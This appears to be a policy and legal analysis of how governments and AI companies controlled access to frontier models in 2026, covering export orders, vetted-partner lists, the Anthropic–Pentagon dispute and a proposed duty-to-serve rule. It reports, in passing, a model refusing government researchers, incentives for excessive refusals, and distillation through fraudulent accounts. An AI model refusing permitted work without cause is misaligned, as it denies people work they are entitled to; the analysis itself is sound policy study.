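Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs a licence for particular exports. The legal grounds it cited were the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation meant to keep American goods from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

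The regulation fits the letter poorly. It concerns particular countries, but the letter covered all foreigners. A licence requirement for sales to Chinese intelligence, for example, would not normally stop a Canadian lawyer from using a chatbot. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Commerce did not say which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

The statutory ground raises the more basic question of whether using Claude remotely counts as an export. Exporting a technology usually means sending it abroad or revealing it to a foreigner. A Claude customer sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the model's parameters or code. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce advised companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export if the underlying technology was not transferred. Mayer Brown also points to the pending Remote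 Access Security Act, which Congress would hardly need if Commerce already had power over remote access.

Commerce's best reply is probably that distillation lets a foreign laboratory copy some of the technology from the answers alone. The Harvard essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that computers run. Engineers can sometimes recover the source code from object code, yet the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States does not cover object code. The comparison is persuasive for ordinary customers but less so for a laboratory running thousands of fraudulent accounts. A letter aimed at such laboratories would have been easier to defend.

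The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has raised the narrower possibility that an individual answer might be controlled technology if it contains information needed to make a controlled item. This could support a rule about instructions for a particular weapon, but Commerce restricted two whole models.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. Legion claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, which it had built its product around (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). It also argued that the order went beyond what the export statute allows. This was a sensible argument because the statute exempts most export-control decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review, so a challenger usually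 has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

Legion dropped the case after Commerce withdrew the order, according to *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026). Under *Fikre*, the withdrawal might not have ended the case if Legion had wanted to continue, but a company has little reason to keep paying lawyers once its service is restored. As a result, no court has decided whether Commerce may issue such an order, and the department could send another developer the same kind of letter.

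### Twenty customers for GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were off, the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 companies on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not expected the government to approve customers individually. Quartz (2026) quotes a staff memo in which Sam Altman said the government was approving access "customer by customer".

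OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, describe OpenAI sending names to officials, who gave feedback. A company that needs the government's goodwill for its next release will treat unfavourable feedback as a refusal. The rejected customer might never learn that anyone had discussed it.

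OpenAI had judged that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, did not reach the "critical" cyber level in its own safety framework, because the model had found flaws in two browsers but had not produced a complete working attack. OpenAI also said that the process kept good tools from cyber defenders, among others, and should not become "the long-term default". The general release came on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

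Critics objected to the arrangement for different reasons. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called it an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, objected to the limits themselves. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) quotes Sacks warning that the country would deviate from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril". A statute with published criteria would address Ball's complaint but might strengthen Sacks's objection by turning a two-week delay into a permanent system.

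### Gold Eagle and the trusted-partner list

Gold Eagle, the government's clearing house for software flaws, launched on 14 July (K&L Gates, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, 2026). Three days later CNBC reported that the programme would also decide which companies got access to new models. According to Constantin's summary of the report in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, the companies' own schemes for vetted users, now needed government approval for their partners.

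Quartz (2026) reports that a White House official denied this, saying that engagement with the companies was voluntary and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

The published documents favour the denial about Gold Eagle. The White House (2026) announcement describes finding flaws and coordinating repairs but does not mention approving customers, and the executive order covers the clearing house and the choice of trusted partners in separate sections. CNBC's anonymous sources may have confused the two, or may have known of plans the documents left out. But the official's broader claim is hard to reconcile with Altman's memo, and it was plainly untrue of the June letter, which Anthropic had to obey.

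The framework was due on 1 August. Officials went through it with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia on 4 August, but Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that they did not plan to publish it. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calling this "baffling".

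Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports an outline of the framework obtained from people briefed at the meetings. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either phrase, and it excludes open-weight models. Several officials conduct the review instead of one responsible office. Outsiders could not tell which "trusted partners" would get early access or whether foreign governments would qualify.

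Some of this secrecy is defensible. Details of how the government measures hacking ability might help an adversary, and thieves could use a list of companies holding a powerful model to choose targets. Neither reason justifies keeping the conditions for joining the list secret. Similarly, the rules for handling anthrax are public, although the locations of the laboratories that handle it are more sensitive.

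The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as perhaps "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". Early access can give a member time to fix flaws and a head start over its competitors.

Later government announcements dealt mainly with the developers' own conduct. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page agreement of 29 September in which six companies promised audits, internal controls and outside evaluations. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. The reported terms include no criteria for choosing customers.

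The companies continued to run their own vetting. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that OpenAI offered its new hacking model to selected members of the highest Daybreak tier, and that the first users included Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), American public-sector security teams that wanted Mythos 5.2 on Amazon's government cloud in December had to pass Anthropic's verification programme and meet further requirements. Even government bodies were applying to a private company for access. It remained unclear how much say officials had in the companies' other choices.

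### Informal lists and statutory licences compared

Under the informal approach, more than 100 organisations regained access to Mythos 5 within two weeks, whereas ATF may take 90 days to process one explosives permit. When a model gains a new ability that no rules cover, officials may reasonably want to start with a few users they already know, but the speed helps only those users. A firm that is not on the list may have to find someone to lobby each time a new model appears, while a licensed firm would already have its permit.

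Licensing also lets customers test whether officials are neutral. If ATF refuses a demolition company, the company gets specific written grounds and can show that it meets the same conditions as a competitor with a permit. The security firm could not compare itself this way with the 20 companies in the GPT-5.6 preview. Published criteria can still be unfair, since a rule requiring $50 million of insurance would apply to everyone equally but exclude almost every small tester.

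Such a rule might well appear if established companies helped to write it. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), a state board made up mostly of practising dentists had told non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. The Supreme Court held that the board was not immune from antitrust law unless the state actively supervised it. A licensing panel full of large security companies could exclude small ones in the same way.

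Private lists are also open to capture, which is harder to see from outside. The June suspension began with a report from Amazon, which sells its own AI models. Amazon also sells Claude to its cloud customers and lost business from the suspension, so there is no good reason to suspect a plot. But under a secret process, another company could report a competitor's weakness to gain an advantage, and nobody outside could check its motives. Anthropic's promise of computing power and staff also shows how a government that can switch off a product might obtain concessions that no statute requires.

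Licensing would intrude on privacy more than the informal system does. The agency would hold fingerprints, criminal records and details of sensitive work for thousands of people. In 2015 the government admitted that hackers had stolen background-check records on more than 21 million people from its personnel office. An agency could reduce the risk to privacy by telling a provider only whether a licence is valid, and by leaving customers' prompts with the provider unless it is investigating someone. The informal system collects less about each person, but OpenAI's customers could not know what officials did with their names.

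The difference matters most for political abuse, and Anthropic's other dispute with the government gives reason to worry. After the company refused to drop limits on the use of Claude for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, and Trump ordered agencies to stop using its products. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* reports that Judge Rita Lin found that this was retaliation that violated the First Amendment and that the government had denied Anthropic the notice it was due. Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that a divided D.C. Circuit panel held in a separate case that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Claude from its supply chain. Judges may therefore disagree about how far to trust a security reason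 even when they have the government's documents.

The administration could punish a company it dislikes much more easily by leaving it off an unpublished list, because the company would have no written grounds to challenge and perhaps no evidence that officials had discussed it. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Supreme Court relied on free speech protections to strike down a rule that let a mayor decide, without real standards, who could put newspaper boxes on the street. It reasoned that such discretion lets an official punish critics without leaving proof. Courts have not settled whether a licence to use an AI model raises the same constitutional problem, but the reasoning applies to any permit that an official can withhold without explanation.

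A statute is not enough by itself. Commerce had one, the export law, when it wrote to Anthropic, but that law gave it a confidential procedure and shielded most of its decisions from ordinary review. The explosives law requires specific grounds, a hearing if the applicant asks for one, and access to a federal appeals court. If Congress licensed AI users through the export system without adding those protections, the June letter would have a stronger legal basis, but customers would be no better off.

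## Private safety gatekeeping as a source of concentrated power

Officials who keep an unpublished list can reward friends and punish critics. When Anthropic or OpenAI decides alone who gets its strongest models, a few unelected executives hold a similar power. Critics argue that this gives the companies influence over whole industries and even governments, even if their safety concerns are sincere. Supporters reply that somebody has to keep dangerous tools from criminals, and that a company able to refuse service can sometimes restrain a state. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, tested the claim that companies can restrain states.

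### How control of access becomes power

The most visible effect is the advantage a company gives its chosen partners. A security firm with early access to Mythos Preview could repair its own products first and win clients from firms that were still waiting. Leicht's *Cut Off* describes start-ups and allied governments reading the list of privileged partners and finding only a limited selection of American corporations.

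Customers who gain access to a model can become dependent on its provider. Suppose, using invented figures, that the three-person security firm builds its business on one model, and that switching would cost it $30,000 in new testing and a client worth $40,000. The firm would then do better to accept any demand that costs it less than $70,000, such as a higher price or a promise not to build a competing scanner. A good, easily adopted substitute would bring that sum close to zero. Leicht explains that even large foreign markets may have little bargaining power, because every new user takes up scarce computing power and a company short of chips therefore loses little by leaving a market unserved.

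A provider also influences what counts as dangerous. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, its extra safeguards covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) reports that users were notified whenever a weaker model took over their request, except in cases of suspected distillation. AI researchers accused the company of misleading them and hampering open-source research. Anthropic apologised and made the distillation safeguard visible on 11 June. Distillation threatens a provider's revenue as well as public safety, and customers could not have contested a restriction they did not know about.

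Customer checks do not limit what a company does with its own models. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face involved an unreleased research model that OpenAI never intended to sell. It also reports Anthropic's statement in June that Claude was writing most of the code added to the company's own software. If models increasingly help build their successors, a company can extend its lead while its customers wait for access. Ramzanali and Rajan's draft bill, which counts a provider's own applications as customers, would probably cover a security scanner but not a research model that nobody can buy.

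### Critics from several directions

The Stimson Center, a foreign-policy think tank in Washington, argues that a model like Mythos will soon be widely available whatever Anthropic does, citing an estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by six to nine months. It also argues that access controls draw money and attention away from repairing software, and points to the administration's proposal to cut $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget. The think tank does not accuse Anthropic of malice, and it concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of its kind, but it fears that less friendly companies will use the precedent.

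*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, objects less to tiered access than to the lack of accountability for it. Companies set their own criteria, and those they exclude have no clear recourse. RUSI also expects private control to turn into state control. Without a shared standard, each company negotiates alone with Washington, and one that has just lost government business will struggle to refuse a "voluntary" request. Companies also have a commercial reason to agree, since giving the government early access can help them win contracts. RUSI contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, which also lets officials demand access to models, but through published legal powers.

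Leicht worries most about countries outside the United States. He expects security limits, chip shortages and American foreign policy to make access to the best models scarce and selective. The Trump administration already links unrelated issues in negotiations, for example by threatening to withhold intelligence to break a deadlock over trade, and Leicht thinks it would eventually use AI access the same way. The June suspension of Fable 5 showed how quickly foreign users could lose a model, although the Commerce Department ordered it, not Anthropic. RUSI lists countries that are already hedging. A British industry coalition plans a "sovereign" model, and Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

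Leicht's remedy relies on leverage instead of legal rights. An allied country could offer American companies cheap electricity for data centres in return for guaranteed access to the best models. If the companies broke the guarantee, they would have expensive buildings and no power. If Washington forced them to break it, they would have a strong reason to lobby against the order. That might work for a country with spare electricity, but a poor country with an unreliable grid has little to offer.

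These critics agree with Huber and Buck, the socialists who want to regulate AI as a utility, about the problem but not the solution. Huber and Buck would give the state more control, whereas the Stimson Center wants to spread control more widely.

### The two letters of July 2026

Two open letters that month set out the main positions. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July, argues that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, weakens competition and leaves critical technology with a handful of providers. It admits that developers cannot control a model's weights after release and that modified copies are hard to trace, but argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. It asks the government to widen access to computing power, fund shared training resources and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.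 It also defends distillation as a normal technique, but accepts targeted legal action against unlawful copying.

The letter began with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which would gain most from a crackdown, were missing. OpenAI and Google signed later, as did Amazon and SpaceX, and by early August the list had 235 names, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Anthropic never joined. Many signatories had commercial reasons to sign. For example, Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Microsoft and Amazon rent them out. Several companies that Anthropic had chosen for early access to Mythos Preview, including CrowdStrike and Cisco, also signed, so benefiting from a restricted release did not stop them from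 opposing restrictions on open models.

Anthropic published its position three days after the letter. Willison reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of cyberattacks, biological attacks and authoritarian governments having better models than America. Amodei called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation but said that Anthropic had never advocated banning open-weight models.

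*Pacing the Frontier* is an open letter from individual employees of AI companies, published on 28 July. It argues that competition prevents any one company or country from slowing down alone. Its single request, reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, is for the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. The letter does not ask anyone to slow down yet. A copy of the list made on the first day (akrolsmir 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) shows 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Willison counted 1,324 a few days later. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

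A person could consistently support both letters, because the first is about who may hold a model and the second is about how fast companies build new ones. OpenAI signed the first as a company, and its chief scientist signed the second.

### Would a joint slowdown create a cartel?

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, published in October after Amodei's essay calling for a joint slowdown, makes the accusation from the right. It argues that AI companies lose money because each must keep spending to match the others. If all of them slowed down, each could spend less without falling behind. Outside evaluators would catch any company that cheated, and costly rules would keep newcomers out. The article compares this to a plan that the president of General Electric promoted during the Great Depression, under which trade associations would keep prices high with the government's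 help.

Its second comparison, which bears on carrier law, is with railway cartels. It argues that they lobbied for published rates because secret discounts had been undermining their high prices. A published price that applies to everyone is also the simplest way to enforce a nondiscrimination duty, so the same rule can protect small customers from favouritism and sellers from price competition.

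The cartel accusation is strongest if the rules bind the companies that are catching up as well as the leaders. If open-weight models are six months behind and the leading companies release nothing new for six months, followers working at their usual speed would catch up completely. A cartel would have little reason to want that. Amodei's preferred regulation covers all American companies at the frontier. But he also wants action against distillation, which some of the fastest followers rely on, and the magazine suspects that open models are the real target. Pacing combined with a crackdown on distillation could protect Anthropic's position much better than pacing alone.

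Supporters answer that they want a public rule because private promises would fail. Nolan reports that experts think the companies need neutral, government-backed checks that hold everyone to the same rules at the same time. Sam Altman had been a leading proponent of acceleration until the Hugging Face break-in, after which he said, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He had a commercial interest in a slowdown, but the break-in had also given him a new reason to be frightened.

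### Small groups and staged release

Spreading a capability also spreads the power to do harm. The Stimson Center itself cites Anthropic's point that even a small chance of misuse adds up as more people use a model. If each customer independently has a probability *p* of causing a disaster in a year, the chance of at least one among *n* customers is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose, for illustration, that each customer independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of misusing a system. The chance that at least one does is then about 0.1 per cent with 100 customers and 63 per cent with 100,000. Vetting lowers the first figure further. Wider access also helps defenders, who can repair a software flaw once and protect everyone who installs the update. The case for openness is therefore fairly good in cybersecurity, but no update can protect people from a new biological virus overnight. Concentrating too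 much power in a few companies is a serious problem, but a reader who fears engineered pandemics may reasonably accept it for a time.

Defenders of the companies also point out that access has widened in stages. Anthropic, for example, started with a few dozen chosen organisations in April and had opened applications to a much wider group by October. RUSI says this consolidates a practice that OpenAI began with GPT-2 in 2019.

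Each stage reduces the company's control over one model, but perhaps not over the market. Leicht expects that by the time everyone has full use of a model, its successor will already be going through the same stages. If a company releases a new model every six months and restricts each one for six months, it always has a model that only its chosen partners can use, even though each restriction is temporary.

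### What Anthropic refused the Department of War

One reply to the critics is that a company with control over its model can refuse a government too. This account of Anthropic's dealings with the U.S. government comes mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for military users was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed offensive hacking and foreign intelligence analysis but had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

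In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. Anthropic also believed that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. The restrictions were only contractual promises. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude, and could not alter the model or shut it down once the military had it.

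Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The judge later remarked that the second threat implied Anthropic was essential to national security, the opposite of what the first implied.

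Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the military up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation, dated 3 March, was narrower and covered work on national-security systems.

OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the ban. OpenAI said the contract allowed all lawful purposes. The contract's limits on autonomous weapons and on monitoring Americans mostly referred to existing law and department policy. OpenAI kept control of its safety filters and supplied its models only through the cloud. Within days, after criticism, it added a clause prohibiting intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Amodei called the arrangement "safety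 theater" in a staff memo that The Information published.

Unlike Anthropic's contractual promise, the filters OpenAI runs can block a request. But the government, which was the customer Anthropic wanted to restrain, can change any limit that depends on the law and department policy by changing that law or policy.

### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, which the First Amendment forbids, and had denied it a chance to respond first. She also held that the definition of a supply-chain risk in the federal statute before her did not fit a company with no access to its model after delivery. She noted that the day after the department signed the designation, one of its senior officials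 emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. Lin did not question the department's right to buy from someone else.

The appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that, in the majority's view, the second statute, a 2018 law on federal purchasing, did not require hostile intent, and it was enough that Claude might fail during an operation. The court cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and evidence that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. Lin had seen similar evidence and found it weak. In her account, a health agency had been using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Amodei had told the department that he had no objection to the operation. The dissenting judge thought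 the 2018 law also required malicious intent.

ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." An army needs to know that its tools will work in battle. But almost every safeguarded model refuses some requests, so the majority's reasoning could apply to any company that builds refusals into its products. Varona's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling leaves companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

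The department can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but the September ruling does not bar other agencies from using it. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear it, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by early December.

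### How much the refusal restrained the state

Anthropic's refusal forced a public argument about surveillance and autonomous weapons that might otherwise have stayed in contract negotiations. It probably did not deprive the military of much, because a government can easily find other suppliers. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI's deal supported his claim. Several companies refusing together would have been a stronger check, but an agreement to do so could raise antitrust problems.

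Hegseth objected that Anthropic wanted a "veto power" over military operations, and that unelected executives should not decide what the armed forces may do. This objection would be strong if Anthropic were the only supplier. But Anthropic was declining one kind of work, and competitors were ready to step in, so the department could do without it. The refusal therefore posed little threat to democratic control, and it was also a weak check on the department.

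A company with a unique capability would be harder to replace or punish. By April, while the lawsuits continued, senior White House officials were discussing cooperation on Mythos with Amodei. Strong models gave Anthropic some protection against the state, and the Stimson Center is worried about that same strength.

### Whom a duty to serve would strengthen

Under a strict duty to serve, the department, like any customer able to pay, could have demanded Claude for all lawful uses, and Anthropic would have had to supply it. Hegseth would not have needed the Defense Production Act. A safety exception might not have protected Anthropic, because judges tend to defer to the military about what national security requires. A nondiscrimination duty would have been less dangerous to Anthropic, because the company could have kept both restrictions by applying them to every customer.

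A duty to serve would also benefit large customers when computing power is short. Suppose a provider can supply 1,000 units, the government orders 900, and 300 small companies order one each. If the provider serves the government first, only 100 of the small companies get anything. If it cuts every order in proportion, the government gets 750 units and each small company gets about 0.83. Lawmakers who wanted to disperse power would have to choose a rationing rule as well as impose a duty to serve, and the government would press for priority.

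A duty to serve could help against officials who want someone excluded, though. In *Pike*, the telephone case from Alabama, the company's duty to its customer meant it could not simply obey the police. An AI provider with a similar duty would have a legal reason to resist when officials hinted that it should drop a customer. The duty would not have kept Fable 5 available in June, because a binding government order would normally override it.

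Which companies owe the duty matters as much as what it requires. Hegseth's announcement, taken literally, barred every cloud company with a military contract from doing business with Anthropic, which needs rented computers to run Claude. If cloud companies had owed Anthropic a duty to serve, they would have had a legal ground for keeping it as a customer after it defied the state. A duty on Anthropic itself, as the model provider, would have made that defiance harder.

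## Rules that combine a duty to serve with safety exceptions

A law could require AI companies to serve the public and still let them refuse a gang that wants to extort a hospital. Nobody has enacted such a law, but broadband and electricity regulators have tried several parts of it, and a bill in Congress contains others. The safety exceptions are the hardest part to write, because they must keep providers from refusing customers at will without forcing them to help people they have good reason to fear.

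### Net neutrality and its exceptions

The Federal Communications Commission's net neutrality rules of 2015 and 2024 barred broadband companies from blocking or slowing lawful content, applications and services. The rules made an exception for reasonable network management, meaning measures with a mainly technical purpose, rather than a business one, that were tailored to that purpose. They also let companies make reasonable efforts to stop copyright infringement and other unlawful activity. Broadband companies therefore had a right to refuse, whereas Ramzanali and Rajan's draft AI bill only excuses a provider from guarding against misuse.

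An earlier dispute shows how a tailoring test works. In 2007 Comcast was interrupting uploads by customers who used BitTorrent, a file-sharing program, and said it was relieving congestion. The Commission found in 2008 that Comcast interfered at all hours, in places with no congestion, and even with customers who used little capacity. BitTorrent also carried video that competed with Comcast's. The company switched to briefly slowing its heaviest users when the network was busy, whatever program they were using. An appeals court ruled in 2010 that the Commission had lacked the authority to act, but nobody had shown that the network needed the broader restriction on BitTorrent.

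Limiting the duty to "lawful" requests would give much less protection in a rule for AI. Security testers write attack code for a living, and possessing it is generally legal, so a provider that had to answer every lawful request would have to write the hospital exploit for the unknown three-person firm. An AI rule also needs its own list of dangers, because a network can easily measure congestion without looking at what anyone sends, but a provider can't easily judge the danger of a model's answer without looking at the content.

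### A model rule

The eight clauses below are one way to write such a rule.

1. *Coverage.* The rule binds companies that sell hosted models to the public, had more than $5 billion in revenue over the past three years, and spent at least $10 billion on AI in that time. It also binds cloud companies that rent computing power to AI developers.
2. *Duty to serve.* A provider accepts every lawful customer in the countries where it sells, at posted prices and on published terms. It need not offer a capability or permit a use that it withholds from everyone.
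3. *Closed list of exceptions.* A provider may refuse a customer only for non-payment, a legal prohibition, an attack on its own systems, specific evidence of serious misuse, or the lack of a user licence for a listed dangerous capability.
4. *Equal restrictions.* Every safety restriction applies to the provider's own products and partners as well. A rival that adopts the same safeguards gets the same access.
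5. *Proof of hazard.* The provider must hold evidence of the danger. The greater the possible harm, the less evidence it needs.
6. *Least restrictive measure.* The provider declines an answer before it withholds a capability, and withholds a capability before it closes an account, unless the narrower step would fail.
7. *Emergency suspension.* The provider may suspend a customer immediately. It must send the customer the main facts within a day, have an uninvolved employee decide within three days, and allow an outside review within 14.
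8. *Records.* The provider keeps its reasons for every customer ban, and a random sample of refused requests, for five years so that an independent auditor can inspect them.

The financial thresholds and the five-year period come from the top tier of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on the safety of the most powerful models. The thresholds exclude small laboratories because people they turn away can usually go elsewhere, and the paperwork would cost these laboratories far more per customer. But a small company might have the only good model for designing proteins, so a regulator should be able to add companies by name. The clause covers cloud companies because an AI developer that has angered the government still needs somewhere to run its models.

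The list of exceptions is closed because a final item such as "other safety reasons" would make the rest redundant. But exceptions can also be too narrow. Sitaraman finds that recent state laws on social media leave companies much less room for reasonable exclusions than American carriers traditionally had. A closed list will also miss new dangers, so a provider should be able to add an exception by filing it with the regulator. The addition would lapse after 60 days unless the regulator adopted it.

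The clause on equal restrictions makes it harder for a provider to use safety as a pretext for refusing rivals, because a rival scanner with the same safeguards as the provider's own would be entitled to the same model.

A provider should have to prove a hazard by showing that its model helps an attacker more than other available tools do. The FRONTIER Act makes a similar comparison but excludes only information that is publicly accessible from a source other than an AI model, so an answer that any open-weight model would give could still count as dangerous. That is sensible for pathogens, but for ordinary hacking tasks the comparison should include open-weight models.

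Auditing need not cost much. If an auditor examines a random sample of 1,000 refusals and finds that 50 were wrong, the estimated error rate is 5 per cent, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, whether the provider refused ten thousand requests or ten million. The auditor could also copy American fair-housing groups, which send landlords pairs of applicants who differ only in race. Two equally qualified security firms could apply for the same capability, with only one mentioning that it plans to sell a scanner. If the provider repeatedly admitted only the firm that did not mention the scanner, the auditor would have good evidence of a pretext without reading any internal messages.

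### Tiers and separate safety teams

The licence exception in the model rule divides capabilities into two tiers. Companies have a duty to serve customers who want ordinary capabilities, while a public body licenses customers for the dangerous ones. Net neutrality used a single standard of reasonableness instead. Such a standard can cover problems nobody foresaw, but the company applies it first and the customer has to challenge the result afterwards. With a list of dangerous capabilities, both know in advance what to expect.

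The list of restricted capabilities has to change as substitutes improve. A regulator could remove a hacking capability automatically once an open-weight model scored within, say, 10 per cent of the best hosted model on a standard test, but keep pathogen design on the list regardless. Kimi K3 could partly exploit known browser flaws but never gained full control, so writing complete browser attacks would stay on the list and explaining a known flaw would not. Listing too many capabilities would leave very little of the duty to serve.

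Another approach is to separate the employees who make safety decisions from those who make sales. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has required a similar separation since the 1990s. Many electricity companies both run transmission lines and sell power over them, so employees who run the lines must work independently of those who market power and may not give them private information about the network. In an emergency, they may share information needed to restore service, but they must record it.

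An AI provider could similarly conceal from its safety reviewers whether an applicant competes with it. This would cost little and prevent some abuse, but it would not stop a chief executive who supervises both departments and wants to exclude a rival. Reviewers also often need to know an applicant's business to judge whether the request makes sense. Concealment therefore works better alongside an outside auditor than in place of one.

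### What the FRONTIER Act would do

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. It would regulate developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The largest developers, those that meet the thresholds borrowed for the model rule, would have to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It would judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for its models' benefits to outweigh their catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

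The assessor would report at least every six months and could see unredacted records. If it found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce. The developer would have to publish a redacted copy of each report.

None of this protects customers from unjustified refusals. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes all nine sections of the bill, and none contains a duty to serve. A developer that refused half of all honest biologists could easily pass its assessment. The bill also gives assessors a reason to prefer refusals. The Under Secretary must revoke an assessor's licence if the models it verified prove unsafe, unless the assessor had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix. Assessors face no penalty for recommending too many restrictions. An amendment could require each report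 to estimate wrongful refusals too.

Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the idea of licensed assessors, expects competition between assessors to improve their methods. Amuse on X, a conservative newsletter, worries that there will be too few assessors, and that developers will wait months for an assessment or shop for a lenient assessor. It recommends published waiting times, written reasons for rejections, and a right to carry evidence from one assessor to another. These are also good ideas for customer licensing, since a security firm could wait just as long for a permit.

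The bill's emergency powers would affect customers most directly. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could apply to particular people, categories of people, uses or means of access, so the Secretary could stop one group from using a model without switching it off for everyone.

A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and could last 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary would have to disclose the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supported it. A final order could last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making new findings. A court in Washington, D.C., could review the order only then, unless the challenge was constitutional. The court could overturn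 the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

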